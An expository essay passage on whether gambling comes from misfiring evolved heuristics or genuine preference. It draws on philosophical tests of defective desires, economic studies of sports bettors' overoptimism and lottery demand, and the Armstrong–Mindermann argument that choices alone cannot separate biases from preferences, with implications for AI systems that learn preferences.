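The table shows the probable result of each test in five cases. All five can involve a misfire, but a lack of fear of cars is not itself a misfire, because no rule for avoiding cars ever evolved.

| Case | Does it depend on a false belief? | Does it conflict with her other preferences? | Does she reject it on reflection? | Is it bad whatever she thinks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Disputed |
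| Taste for sugar | Rarely | If she wants to lose weight | Sometimes | No |
| Sex with contraception | No | Rarely | Rarely | Most people think not |
| Love for an adopted child | No | No | No | No |
| Fear of snakes but not of cars | Sometimes | If safety is her only concern | Often | No |

Parents' love for an adopted child is the clearest counterexample to the argument that a preference is discredited if it comes from a misfire. Looking after a baby from birth used to be a good sign that it was a relative, but in adoption it isn't. The parents know the child isn't related to them, so they aren't mistaken, and they would be horrified by an offer to remove that love.

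The tests give different results for the fear of snakes. Suppose a walk in the woods carries a one-in-ten-million chance of a fatal snakebite, and a drive to the shops carries a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash. A woman who refuses the walk but takes the drive is choosing badly if she cares only about staying alive. If she is still afraid after a vivid presentation of these figures, her fear passes Brandt's test. She may still reject it on reflection. Since being afraid is unpleasant, she also has some reason to avoid the woods. Watson notes that this kind of reason is peculiar, because she could satisfy it just as well by getting rid of the fear.

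The tests can also give different answers about whether the fault lies in a desire or in a person's disapproval of it. Watson describes a man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil. He rejects them on reflection, so they fail that test. But if he is wrong about the devil, his disapproval would disappear if he faced the facts, not his inclinations.

Whether a misfire explanation discredits a taste for sugar depends mostly on what else the person wants. A dieter's enjoyment of pudding conflicts with her diet, but she may resolve the conflict by eating less pudding without wishing she enjoyed it less.

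### Different gamblers, different verdicts

The gambling row is the most uncertain in the table because people gamble for very different reasons. The woman who has won twice and expects a third win fails the first test but may pass all the others.

The reflective test would give a different result for Mollie, the video poker player who knew her chances but felt less and less able to stop. If she wanted her desire to stop to overcome her desire to play, she was like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, and her wish to play failed the test. If she valued the hours of absorption and disliked only the cost, the result is less clear.

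The woman who budgets $50 for an evening's excitement passes the first three tests. Anyone who wants to call her preference defective has to use the fourth and explain why excitement is a bad thing to buy. A player who never asks whether she wants to be a gambler is harder to judge. She passes the test of reflection only because she never reflects, so passing it is very little evidence that her preference is sound.

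These four women could all have the same evolved mechanism and lose the same amount of money. Proof that the mechanism evolved for foraging would explain something about each of them, but it would not show which of them, if any, wanted the wrong thing.

### Reflection evolved too

One objection is that reflection is also a product of evolution. When a woman disapproves of her own gambling, she relies on a wish for security and a concern for her reputation, which selection presumably shaped as much as it shaped her love of suspense. It isn't obvious why she should use one set of evolved feelings to judge another.

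Strawson's argument about free will in *Freedom and Resentment* suggests a reply. He asks whether we should stop resenting people if it turned out that causes outside their control determine everything they do. He points out that when we stop resenting a particular person, perhaps because he is severely deluded, our reason isn't that his behaviour was determined in a sense that might apply to everyone's. Likewise, if evolution shaped every desire and every way of thinking about desires, we can't use its influence to decide which ones to distrust. Evolution also shaped the reasoning behind the objection, so if an evolved origin were enough to discredit reflection, it would discredit the objection too.

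Watson, though not writing about evolution, argues that a person can reject some of her aims only by relying on others that she keeps. If she tried to set them all aside at once, she would have no basis for rejecting any of them. The woman at breakfast can question her wish for security, but only by appealing to something else she cares about.

This reply answers only the general objection to reflection, and there may still be particular reasons to distrust it. According to the LessWrong post, people evolved an inflated view of themselves because it helps them impress others. If so, a gambler may call her habit shameful because saying so makes her look respectable. We could take her more seriously if she also avoided casinos when nobody would know, and less seriously if she disapproved of gambling only in front of her sister.

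The reply also doesn't guarantee that reflection will give an answer. She may calmly approve of gambling when she thinks about it on Friday, and just as calmly disapprove of it on Monday. Watson accepts that people have some conflicts they can't resolve, and that on some matters they don't know what to say.

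## How much betting comes from error and how much from preference

We can ask whether a gambler would bet less if she judged the odds correctly and kept to her own plans, even if she can't decide whether she approves of gambling. Economists have tried to measure this for sports betting and state lotteries. They conclude that errors account for a good deal of the gambling in both, though the kinds of error differ between the two.

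### Bettors who expect to break even

Brown and colleagues advertised on social media for Americans who bet on sports at least once a week and had staked at least $100 in the past month. Participants had to link their betting accounts to the study, so the researchers could see every bet instead of relying on memory. Of the 6,155 people who qualified, 444 shared complete records and answered three surveys over two months in 2024. The median participant had been staking $153 a week, and more than a quarter over $1,000.

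In each survey, participants estimated how much they would win or lose for every $100 they bet over the next thirty days. On average they expected to break even, but they lost $7.50 per $100. At that rate, someone who bets $153 a week loses about $600 a year.

Boasting or misreading the question probably doesn't explain the participants' predictions. Offering money for accuracy made no difference to their answers, and they didn't exaggerate when the researchers asked the same question about past bets. If anything, they remembered doing worse than they had. They seem to have known roughly how they had done and still expected to do better. Brown and colleagues suggest that bettors may attribute their losses to bad luck and their wins to skill. This is easier to believe about football than about slot machines, since fans know something about the teams, even if the betting company usually knows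 more.

One month's results are mostly luck, so a bettor who expected to break even and lost 30 cents on the dollar may not have been badly mistaken. The researchers used the details of each bet to adjust for luck, and compared each person's predictions across surveys to adjust for careless answers. After these adjustments, 9 per cent of participants were too pessimistic about their returns, while 10 per cent were too optimistic by more than 20 cents per dollar.

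The most optimistic bettors tended to favour *parlays*, bets that combine several predictions and pay only if all of them come true. People who staked a large share of their money on parlays overestimated their returns by 18 cents per dollar more than people who staked little on them. The heavy parlay bettors lost much more than other bettors, but their forecasts of their own returns didn't reflect this.

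Part of the difference may arise because combining bets compounds a bettor's overconfidence. Suppose a bet on one match has a 50 per cent chance of winning and returns $1.90 for every dollar staked. It loses 5 cents per dollar on average. A fan who thinks his chance is 55 per cent expects to gain 4.5 cents, so he is wrong by 9.5 cents. If he combines four such bets, a win returns $13.03 per dollar, but his chance of winning is only 1 in 16, and he loses about 19 cents on average. If he overrates his chance on each match by the same amount as before, he expects to gain about 19 cents, so he is wrong by about 38 cents.

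When Brown and colleagues compared bets with similar odds, parlays were still associated with greater optimism, and the odds themselves made no separate difference. Long odds therefore don't seem to fully explain this optimism, and the tendency to overweight small probabilities, which natural selection may have favoured, can't account for all of it. The experiment doesn't show whether parlays make people too optimistic or attract people who already are.

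### Paying to bet less

Self-control is harder to measure, because a bettor who stakes $200 on a Sunday may have wanted to do exactly that. Brown and colleagues used their two-cent payment for each dollar cut from betting, the "Bet Less Bonus", to look for people who would pay to change their own future behaviour. Before learning whether they would get the bonus for the next thirty days, participants chose between it and various fixed sums of money. Their choices showed how much they valued the bonus.

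Suppose a woman expects to bet $1,500 next month, or $1,000 if she is offered a bonus that would pay her $10 for betting $500 less. The first dollar she cuts was barely worth betting, so she loses almost no fun by giving it up, but the fun she loses rises to almost two cents for the last dollar, where it matches the bonus and she stops cutting. The average is about one cent per dollar, so she loses about $5 worth of fun in total. If she is content with how she bets, the bonus is worth $10 − $5 = $5 to her. If she would turn down a guaranteed $8 to get the bonus, she must see $3 of extra value in betting $500 less, which means she thinks her future self will overvalue betting each of those dollars by 0.6 cents.

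By this method, the bonus would have been worth an average of $15.72 to participants if they had no self-control problems. They valued it at $17.58, 12 per cent more. They expected it to reduce their betting by $274, so they were willing to pay about 0.7 cents for each dollar they would not bet.

Participants on average bet slightly less than they had predicted. If they had failed to foresee their own lack of self-control, they should have bet more than they predicted, and this estimate of the self-control problem would be too low. In this group, then, the self-control problem was only about a tenth as large as the overoptimism.

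The group was unusual, however. It was 96 per cent male, and 82 per cent had a university degree. Participants averaged 2.9 points on a standard questionnaire about gambling problems, compared with 6.8 in a separate survey of weekly sports bettors. Only 2 per cent said they bet because they were unable to stop. The researchers say they did not design the study to examine severe problem gambling, so we can learn little from it about someone like Mollie, the video poker player who felt less and less able to stop.

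### How much the errors matter

To work out how these errors affect betting, the researchers compare what a bettor does with what she would do without them. In slightly simplified form, she chooses her total stake *x* to maximise

(*r* + *γ*O + *γ*S)*x* + *z*(*x*),

where *r* is her true average return per dollar, *γ*O is the amount by which she overestimates it, *γ*S is the extra pull of the moment, and *z* is her enjoyment. Without errors, she would maximise *rx* + *z*(*x*). An error of eight cents therefore has the same effect on her betting as a subsidy of eight cents per dollar.

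The average participant said that a one-cent rise in the price would reduce their betting by about 11 per cent. If that rate holds for larger changes, a bettor who overestimates their returns by 7.5 cents would bet about 56 per cent less with correct beliefs, since e^(−0.11 × 7.5) ≈ 0.44. Removing a self-control problem of 0.7 cents would reduce their betting by only about 7 per cent. These estimates are rough because the researchers asked about a price change of only two cents. Correcting beliefs would probably reduce total betting by less than 56 per cent, because the heaviest bettors were less optimistic than the others.

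Brown and colleagues estimate that a tax of about 5 cents on each dollar staked would do the most good, and that it would reduce betting by about 30 per cent. American taxes on sports betting averaged about 2 cents in 2023. But a uniform tax also falls on bettors who make no mistakes, and they estimate that it would achieve only half the benefit of a tax matched to each person's errors.

They also asked participants how much money they would want to stop betting on their linked accounts for thirty days. On average, the benefits people saw in betting were larger than the cost of their overoptimism. A complete ban would therefore probably make these bettors worse off, even though many bet too much by their own standards.

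### Showing people their losses

If bettors are too optimistic, showing them their past results seems an obvious remedy. Some betting companies already do this, and Australia requires it every month. Brown and colleagues told a random half of the participants exactly how much they had won or lost per $100 that year, then let them revise their predictions.

When people learned that their past returns were better or worse than they remembered, they raised or lowered their predictions by about 0.09 cents for each cent of difference. But they hadn't overestimated their past returns on average, so the average prediction hardly changed. The most optimistic bettors were no more likely than the others to overestimate their past returns, so their predictions didn't become more realistic either. Correcting their optimism would require convincing them that next month's returns will be like last month's.

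The researchers also required half of the participants, again chosen at random, to enter a weekly limit on each account. Anyone who didn't want a limit could enter $9,999,999. Some people chose limits low enough to restrict their betting, and almost all of them showed signs of a self-control problem. But many people with such signs left themselves free to bet as much as before. On average, the limits would have reduced betting by 3 per cent, while the self-control estimate implies that people wanted to reduce it by about 8 per cent.

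Bettors probably refused limits partly because they didn't know how much they would want to bet. A man who wants to bet less in general may still want to be able to bet heavily on a weekend during the play-offs. If so, his refusing a limit is weak evidence that he is happy with how much he bets. Asking a casino for a ban is likewise only partial evidence that a bettor is unhappy with how much he bets.

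### What moves lottery sales

Lottery players have no teams to study, so they have less reason than sports bettors to think they can beat the odds. Americans still spent $87 billion on state lotteries in 2019, or $679 per household. *What Drives Demand for State-Run Lotteries?* (Lockwood, Allcott and colleagues, 2025) combines ticket sales records with a national survey to explain this spending. The 2021 working-paper version gives the details.

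The sales records contain natural experiments. When nobody wins the jackpot in Powerball or Mega Millions, the two largest multi-state games, the money carries over to the next draw. Whether somebody wins depends on luck as well as the number of tickets sold, so jackpots grow partly at random. In California the second prize carries over too. Each game also raised its ticket price from $1 to $2.

Adding 10 cents to the jackpot's average value per ticket increased sales by nearly a fifth. At odds of one in 300 million, that takes about $30 million in extra prize money. Changes in the second prize had no detectable effect, although the second prize was sometimes worth more per ticket than the jackpot. Doubling the ticket price reduced sales by roughly 40 per cent. Buyers responded more than three times as strongly to a dollar of average jackpot value as to a dollar of price.

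A lottery player who cared only about her average winnings would value 10 cents off the ticket price as much as a jackpot increase that raised those winnings by 10 cents, and a cautious player would prefer the discount. Buyers evidently give the jackpot far more weight than its probability justifies. They may be making a mistake, or they may be paying for the daydream. A $400 million jackpot may give them a better daydream than a $40 million one, and the second prize may give them none. Because the sales figures fit both explanations, Lockwood and colleagues also needed to find out what buyers know and enjoy.

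### The 43 per cent estimate

They surveyed 2,879 Americans in 2020 and asked how much they spent on lottery tickets in an average month. The survey also measured six possible sources of error:

- feeling that one plays too much
- poor financial knowledge and arithmetic
- mistakes about chance, such as expecting heads after a run of tails
- expecting to do better than the average player
- wrong beliefs about how much lotteries pay out
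- overestimating how much happier money makes people

Other questions asked how willing people were to take risks, whether the lottery seemed fun, and whether they enjoyed thinking about winning. The researchers then estimated an equation of the form

ln(*s* + 1) = *τb* + *βx* + *ε*,

where *s* is monthly spending in dollars, *b* stands for the six error scores, and *x* for tastes, income, education and other characteristics. Spending that *b* and *x* don't explain goes into *ε*. To predict a person's spending without errors, they set her error scores to zero and left everything else as it was.

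Suppose a woman spends $20 a month, and her error scores add 0.5 to the left side of the equation. Without them, her predicted spending would be 21/e^0.5 − 1, or about $11.74, 41 per cent less. When Lockwood and colleagues did this calculation for everyone in the survey, predicted total spending fell by 43 per cent. They repeated the survey a year later to correct for unreliable answers, and the estimate rose to 47 per cent.

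Poor financial knowledge, mistakes about chance and self-control problems accounted for the reduction. The average person thought that lotteries return only 29 per cent of their takings as prizes, but the true figure is 60 per cent. Correcting this belief alone would probably have the opposite effect and lead people to buy more tickets. Sports bettors, by contrast, thought betting was cheaper than it is. The lottery estimate may be low because people were thinking of Powerball and Mega Millions, where a ticket is worth only about 30 to 33 per cent of its price. If so, they were nearly right about those games.

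### Why the other 57 per cent may not be preference

The remaining 57 per cent of lottery spending may not all reflect what people really want, because the survey measured only six kinds of error. If someone buys a ticket out of habit every time she pays for petrol, or because she feels an urge whenever she sees the sign, her purchase falls in the 57 per cent unless it happens to be reflected in one of the six scores. The published abstract comes close to treating all of this spending as preference when it attributes it to "other factors such as anticipatory utility or entertainment value".

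Some tastes may themselves rest on errors. If a man enjoys the lottery because he wrongly thinks he is quite likely to win, the equation still attributes some of his spending to fun, because it holds his enjoyment constant. Adding the questions about tastes made the estimated effects of the errors considerably smaller. This could have happened because tastes explain much of the spending or because some tastes rest on errors.

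There are equally good reasons to think that 43 per cent is too high. People who are bad at arithmetic differ from others in many ways, and a survey can't ask about all of them. They may have duller jobs, more friends who play, or a shop nearby that sells tickets, any of which could lead them to bet more, and a course in statistics wouldn't change that. The self-control score may be a result of spending rather than a cause of it, since a woman who spends $200 a month is more likely to say that she plays too much than a woman who spends $5.

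Poor test scores may also reflect guessing. Chavez Padilla, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Cognitive Skills and Personality Traits to Economic Preferences*, find that psychological measures have little direct influence on preferences but strongly affect how erratically people choose and how often they guess. If this is true of lottery players, low scorers may buy tickets more haphazardly without having a false belief to correct. People who guess at the arithmetic questions may also guess when asked how much they spend on tickets.

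Lockwood and colleagues warn that their prediction is not an estimate of what would happen if the errors disappeared. To test that directly, researchers could teach a randomly chosen group of lottery players about probability and see whether they bought fewer tickets than the rest. The size of the errors matters for policy. In the Lockwood team's model, today's big lotteries benefit society overall, mainly by raising public money, but they would do more harm than good if the errors were more than about twice as large as estimated.

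### Deciding what counts as a mistake

Neither group could calculate anything until it had decided which reasons for gambling to treat as errors.

| Reason for gambling | Brown and colleagues | Lockwood and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong belief about returns | Error | Error |
| Gambling more than she would choose in advance | Error | Error, if she says she plays too much |
| Poor arithmetic | Error only if it distorts the returns she expects | Error |
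| Enjoying the hope of winning | Preference | Preference |
| Anything the researchers didn't measure | Preference | Preference |

Brown and colleagues could easily have made some of these decisions differently. Suppose a fan enjoys a match more because he wrongly thinks his bet will win. They count the money he expects to make as an error, but they count the extra enjoyment as real. They also give a bettor's advance plans priority over what he wants at the time, citing evidence that problem gamblers can't properly weigh consequences when they feel a compulsion to gamble. That is a good reason for problem gamblers, but it is less clear why the earlier plans of a man who gets carried away at the play-offs once a year should take priority.

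More recent work on risky choices suggests that even careful tests for mistakes can disagree. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with more than 4,000 people recruited online, who were not selected as gamblers. In a typical task, someone chose between $14 for certain and a 50 per cent chance of $30. The safe option was worth slightly less than the gamble on average in half the tasks and slightly more in the other half, so people who cared only about the average would have chosen it half the time. Participants chose it 74 per cent of the time, and the researchers applied three tests to see whether this caution was a mistake.

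One test asked people to write down the chances and prizes. Those who got them right were more cautious than those who got them wrong, so the caution didn't seem to come from misunderstanding. Another test asked people how confident they were in each choice, and by that measure the less cautious choices looked like the mistakes. A third test removed the risk. People chose, for example, between $14 and half of $30, so they only had to do the arithmetic. Many made errors that resembled their caution about real risks, which suggests that the caution was a mistake after all.

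Bernheim and colleagues don't think the last two tests are reliable. People often said they lacked confidence just because they didn't know whether they would win. In the tasks without risk, many didn't notice that there was no risk, and the resemblance was much weaker among those who did. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment* makes a similar objection to an earlier experiment by Ryan Oprea, in which 75 per cent of participants made errors on questions that checked their understanding. But the test of understanding has a weakness too, because it missed many plainly wrong choices in the tasks without risk.

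Brown and colleagues measure sports bettors' optimism by asking what they expect to win. This tests understanding, so it would miss a bettor who knows the odds and still chooses badly by his own standards. Another option is to show people their own choices and ask what they think of them. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) develops such a procedure for decisions about risk. A similar exercise might help a lottery player who ignores a valuable second prize. She might say that she never noticed it, or that she only wanted to dream about the jackpot.

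### What the figures mean for the four positions

The sports bettors' optimism is the best evidence for the view that a mechanism errs while people's values are sound. Most of these bettors would presumably prefer to keep their money, other things being equal, and they misjudge how much they will lose. The figures give less support to the version of this view in which an urge overrides what people want, at least among these fairly well-off bettors. That version may still be right about people with severe gambling problems.

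Of the sports bettors, 81 per cent said betting makes sport more fun to watch, which supports the view that gambling reflects what gamblers want. But 39 per cent said they bet because they win money on average. Losses can be treated as the price of entertainment only for people who know how much they lose on average, and the average sports bettor expected to lose nothing.

Defenders of heuristics would expect people to do badly when a game gives them poor information. The optimism about parlays fits this, and so does the lack of excessive optimism about payouts among lottery players, who have no illusion of skill. Sports bettors are harder for these defenders to explain, because they made unrealistic predictions despite having plenty of experience and remembering their results quite well.

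We can't tell from the figures whether the values themselves are evolved rules of thumb, or whether anyone should give them up. Both groups of economists take people's enjoyment as given. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that evidence could ever show that a person's standards are wrong if she already understands all the consequences of her choice.

None of these studies tests whether the errors have an evolutionary cause. A bettor might overrate his chances because confidence helped our ancestors, but he might equally have learned to from commentators and advertisements. The lottery survey included questions about runs of coin tosses but none about where people's expectations came from. Errors could account for half of all gambling without any of them being a misfire of an evolved heuristic.

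## Whether choices alone can tell a bias from a preference

There is a mathematical argument that a record of someone's choices, however long, can't show which of them were mistakes. If it is right, economists could watch a gambler for years, at every machine and every price, and still be unable to identify her mistakes without first deciding what counts as an error.

The argument comes from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide whatever produces a person's behaviour into two parts. The *reward* is what she wants, written as a score for each thing she might do in each situation. The *planner* is the procedure that turns those wants into actions, and it includes her beliefs, habits and biases. In symbols,

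*p*(*R*) = *π*,

where *R* is the reward, *p* is the planner, and *π* is her *policy*, a list of what she would do in every situation. We can observe only *π*. It is like knowing that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to say what they are.

### Three players at one machine

A woman keeps betting $1 a spin on a machine that returns 90 cents on average, though she is free to leave. At least three combinations of planner and reward fit her behavior.

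| What she wants | How she chooses | Playing compared with leaving, by her own reckoning |
|---|---|---|
| Money, and suspense worth 15 cents a spin | Knows the odds and picks the better option | 5 cents better |
| Only money | Believes the machine returns $1.05 and picks what seems better | 5 cents better |
| Only money | Knows the odds and reliably picks the worse option | 10 cents worse |

Over 500 spins, all three women lose $50 on average. The woman who likes suspense gets $75 worth of it, so locking her out of the casino would cost her $25. Locking out the other two would save them $50 each. A notice giving the true odds would be enough to help the woman with the false belief, but it wouldn't help the woman who picks the worse option, because she already knows the odds. Telling her falsely that the machine returned $1.05 would work better, because she would then think playing was the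 better option and walk away.

More observation can rule out some versions of these explanations. If the machine started returning $1.10, only the woman who picks the worse option would leave. But for each explanation we rule out, a similar one still fits the choices we observe. Someone who stops playing after seeing the odds may have been wrong about them, or she may have known them all along and enjoy suspense only when nobody reminds her of them.

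Armstrong and Mindermann prove the point for an observer who already knows what a person would do in every possible situation. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour. The proof only needs a planner that ignores the reward and produces the person's behaviour regardless. We could say that the woman at the slot machine wants only to grow turnips, and that her planner turns this wish into pressing the button.

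Anyone who wants to help her therefore risks doing serious harm. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the helper does, under some reward that fits the evidence the loss would be at least half as large as the worst any helper could cause.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists usually reject explanations like the turnip story by preferring simpler ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair of planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, some very silly pairs are among the simplest. In one, the woman wants nothing, and her planner is a list of what she does. In another, she only ever wants to do exactly what she is doing.

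Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest program for her behaviour is a million bits long. Any pair that fits her will reproduce her behaviour if we add an instruction to run the planner on the reward, which might take 100 bits. Every such pair must therefore be at least 999,900 bits long, because a shorter one would give us a program for her behaviour of under a million. We can build a silly pair by adding perhaps 200 bits of instructions to the shortest program, for a total of 1,000,200. So the pair that most of us would consider sensible can be at most 300 bits shorter than the silly one.

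We can also reverse the sensible pair without changing the behaviour, by putting a minus sign in front of the reward and having the planner aim for the lowest score instead of the highest. In the reversed pair, the woman hates money and suspense instead of liking them, and always does what she likes least. Two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of a program, so we can't use simplicity to decide whether she loves suspense or hates it.

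The proof assumes a programming language in which all these steps are short. Ordinary languages meet this condition, but someone could invent one in which the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible pair. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, and counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't seem to help.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complex than the silly ones, in which case Occam's razor would favour the wrong answer. They reason that a full account of someone's biases contains details that her behaviour doesn't settle, such as how far an irrelevant number distorts the price she would pay for chocolate. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, as they do about Allais's gambles. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity can't separate the sensible pair from its twin.

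They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people want or how they reason that observation can't supply. We make them all the time. Two strangers who see a red-faced man shouting will agree that he is angry, but only because they assume much the same things about people.

### If we assume she is rational

The most common normative assumption is that people choose rationally, apart from some random noise. Economists have long used this assumption to infer what people want from what they choose, and computer scientists call a similar method *inverse reinforcement learning*. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and report that, even under this assumption, different rewards can explain the same choices.

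For example, a woman might drive to a casino every Friday and play. Perhaps she would pay $5 to avoid the drive, and the play is worth $15 to her after her losses. Or perhaps the drive is worth $10 to her, she doesn't care about the play, and she would pay $15 to avoid leaving the casino without playing. On both accounts, going and playing is worth $10 to her, going and not playing is worth −$5, and staying at home is worth nothing, so she behaves the same way while the casino is open. If it closed down, she would stay at home on the first account and still go for a drive on the second.

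The general rule is that a rational person's behaviour stays the same if we replace her reward *r* with

*r*′(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + *β*E[*h*(*s*′)] − *h*(*s*),

where *s* is her situation, *a* is what she does, *s*′ is the situation that follows, and *β* is the weight she gives to the future. The function *h* can attach any amount to each situation. In the example, it is $15 at the casino and zero elsewhere, and *β* is 1. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the matching theorem, that behaviour determines a reward only up to a change of this kind.

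Watching a rational person in two sufficiently different settings can remove most of this ambiguity, but it may not help if we don't know how she plans. Nor does a good fit to her choices show that a model has her preferences right. Rawat and Rust describe a trivial formula that fits any record of choices perfectly and usually gives the wrong rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) likewise warns that a method that assumes the wrong model of behaviour can return a definite reward that isn't the person's own. An economist who assumed that all gamblers know the odds would conclude that the woman who expects $1.05 back gets at least ten cents' worth of enjoyment from each spin, and nothing in her choices would show that he was wrong.

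Researchers can also reverse the method by assuming what someone wants and inferring what she believes. Rawat and Rust give the example of professional tennis players. The players presumably want to win the game, so researchers could use the direction of their serves to infer how they thought each serve affected their chances. To do this with a slot machine player, we would have to assume that she wants only money, which is what is in dispute.

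### Allowing for particular errors

A more promising approach is to specify in advance which errors people might make, then infer both their errors and what they want. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, try this on simulated people walking to lunch. Alice takes the shortest path towards a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop she passes on the way. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the shop and reaches the café.

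Their program models many possible walkers, who differ in their tastes, in their beliefs about which places are open, in how random their choices are, and in how they treat delay. Some use *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of a reward *d* days away by 1 + *kd*. If *k* is 1, a walker prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to her now. But she prefers $110 in 31 days (worth $3.44 now) to $100 in 30 days (worth $3.23). Such a walker can set out for the café and change her mind outside the doughnut shop. Beth foresees this and avoids the shop, like the gambler who takes the long way home.

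In one test, a walker ate doughnuts on two days and took Beth's route to the café on a third. A method that assumes rational choice with some noise would conclude that she prefers doughnuts. The program gave a 59 per cent probability that she prefers the café, and 54 per cent of the 50 people who saw the same walks agreed. With a margin of error of seven points, 54 per cent is hardly different from an even split, so this result only weakly supports the program. The result was clearer when 120 people saw a walker who had gone to the café twice before. They rated temptation as the most plausible explanation of walks like Alice's and Beth's.

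The program separates bias from preference by assuming that people make only the listed kinds of error and that a person's real preference is the one she has before discounting for delay. These normative assumptions don't come from the walks, so someone could reply that Alice simply loves doughnuts whenever they are close. Evans and colleagues check their program against human judgement, but they say the field needs a better standard.

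Their method also assumes that people keep choosing in the same way. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points this out and studies how to infer what someone wants while she is still learning. A newcomer who splits her evening equally between two slot machines may not yet know which she prefers.

### Errors that help the observer

If an observer knows exactly how someone errs, the errors can reveal more about her wants than perfect rationality would. A common model of noisy choice gives the probability that a woman plays as

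1 / (1 + e^(−*βd*)),

where *d* is how much better playing is for her than leaving, and *β* is now how reliably she picks the better option. If she plays on 73 nights in 100, *βd* is about 1. An observer who knows that *β* is 1 can work out that *d* is 1 as well. A perfectly rational woman would play every night whether *d* were 1 or 100, so her choices would show only that she prefers playing.

But the observer has to know *β*. If he doesn't, *d* could just as well be 2 and *β* one half, or both could be −1, in which case she would be happier at home.

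Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, find the same benefit in simulations. In one simulation, a driver merging into traffic had one of four sets of preferences. Drivers who planned well ahead behaved much the same whatever they preferred, so watching them revealed almost nothing about their preferences. Short-sighted drivers overtook only if they cared enough about speed, and watching them removed about half of the observer's uncertainty.

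Treating a systematic bias as random noise could give the observer worse results than ignoring the behaviour altogether. Assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength was often good enough. Theoretical results are less encouraging. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports that even tiny errors in a model of behaviour can sometimes lead to almost unlimited errors in the inferred reward.

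Chan and colleagues used simulated people because nobody can look up a real person's reward to check an answer. They built in a normative assumption by telling the observer what kind of planner it was watching. The simulations show how useful this knowledge would be, but not how to get it.

Schwarzer and colleagues propose learning to separate biases from preferences from cases in which we already know what people want. They train a program to infer rewards from behaviour, using examples labelled with the correct rewards. They prove that, with enough data, this works as well as the evidence allows, provided that people behave the same way in new cases as in the training examples. Their main tests used simulated robots.

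For gambling, researchers could start with experiments like the one by Scheibehenne and colleagues, in which students bet on a random machine or a faulty one. If the students wanted to win, their losing bets show the kinds of mistakes people make, and the program could look for the same mistakes in casino records. This assumes that no student avoided the faulty machine because it was dull, and that people make the same kinds of mistakes in casinos as in laboratories.

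### Errors that save effort

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues object in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that any list of known biases may leave out important ones. They suggest instead expecting errors that come from using limited time, memory and attention sensibly, an idea known as *resource rationality*. For example, acting from habit saves the effort of planning. They say this approach may avoid the problem Armstrong and Mindermann found.

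The idea does give a reason to doubt that anyone is like the woman who reliably picks the worse option. She has to find the better option before she can avoid it, so her error saves her no effort. The normative assumption here is that people use their limited resources to get what they want. It is plausible, but choices alone can't confirm it, because the twin who hates money and suspense would make the same ones.

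Resource rationality also gives more weight to choices people make after longer thought, so a gambler's decision at breakfast counts for more than her next press of the button. This approach explains why she doesn't keep a running total of every spin, but it explains less well why she has never spent ten minutes adding up a year of losses. Long thought also doesn't always lead to a decision to stop. Mollie, the video poker player, understood her situation very well and still found it harder and harder to leave.

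Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that a single score can represent everything people want, because people sometimes can't rank two options. When they can't, an observer has no single reward to find.

### What evolved heuristics can add

Evidence about how a person made a choice can also help show what they wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a strong hand and staying in while Bob bets confidently against her. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe, because of his confidence, that he has the better hand. We could tell which if we could see whether her decision depended on the cards or on Bob's manner.

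Researchers who study wanting and liking also try to measure gamblers' mental states, but they still have to assume that a particular brain signal or facial expression indicates pleasure.

An evolutionary account of a heuristic is a claim about what happens inside a person, so it can suggest which planners to expect. If people have a rule for finding clumped food, a gambler should be more inclined to continue after a win than after a loss. Suppose she plays on after 80 per cent of wins and 60 per cent of losses. An observer who knows about the rule might attribute the extra 20 percentage points to it, and so avoid overestimating how much she enjoys playing.

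Evolution gives us almost no reason to rule out the twins, because selection acts on what animals do. An animal that hates food and always does what it hates would eat exactly as much as a normal one and leave as many descendants. We reject this twin because we assume that animals generally want the things they work to get.

In practice, it is also hard to tell whether a heuristic belongs to the planner or the reward. The foraging rule could make a forager expect more fruit, which is part of the planner, or want to carry on, which is part of the reward. Evidence that the rule evolved supports both equally. To find out which one keeps a gambler playing after a win, we would have to ask what she expects or show her the odds, and then assume that her answer or reaction means what it seems to mean.

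We also can't work out what she wants from what the rule evolved to achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a proposal to treat apparent irrationality as the best use of limited computation in ancestral conditions. They object that it assumes people have roughly the same goals as evolution, which they think is certainly false. Knowing about evolved heuristics can therefore suggest what form an error will take, but we need other grounds for calling it an error.

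### Systems that learn from choices

The problem has practical consequences because some AI systems learn what people want from what they choose. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that inferred drivers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Assuming drivers are fairly rational probably does little harm there, since most want a quick and safe journey. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that developers make a similar assumption when they train language models on people's choices between answers.

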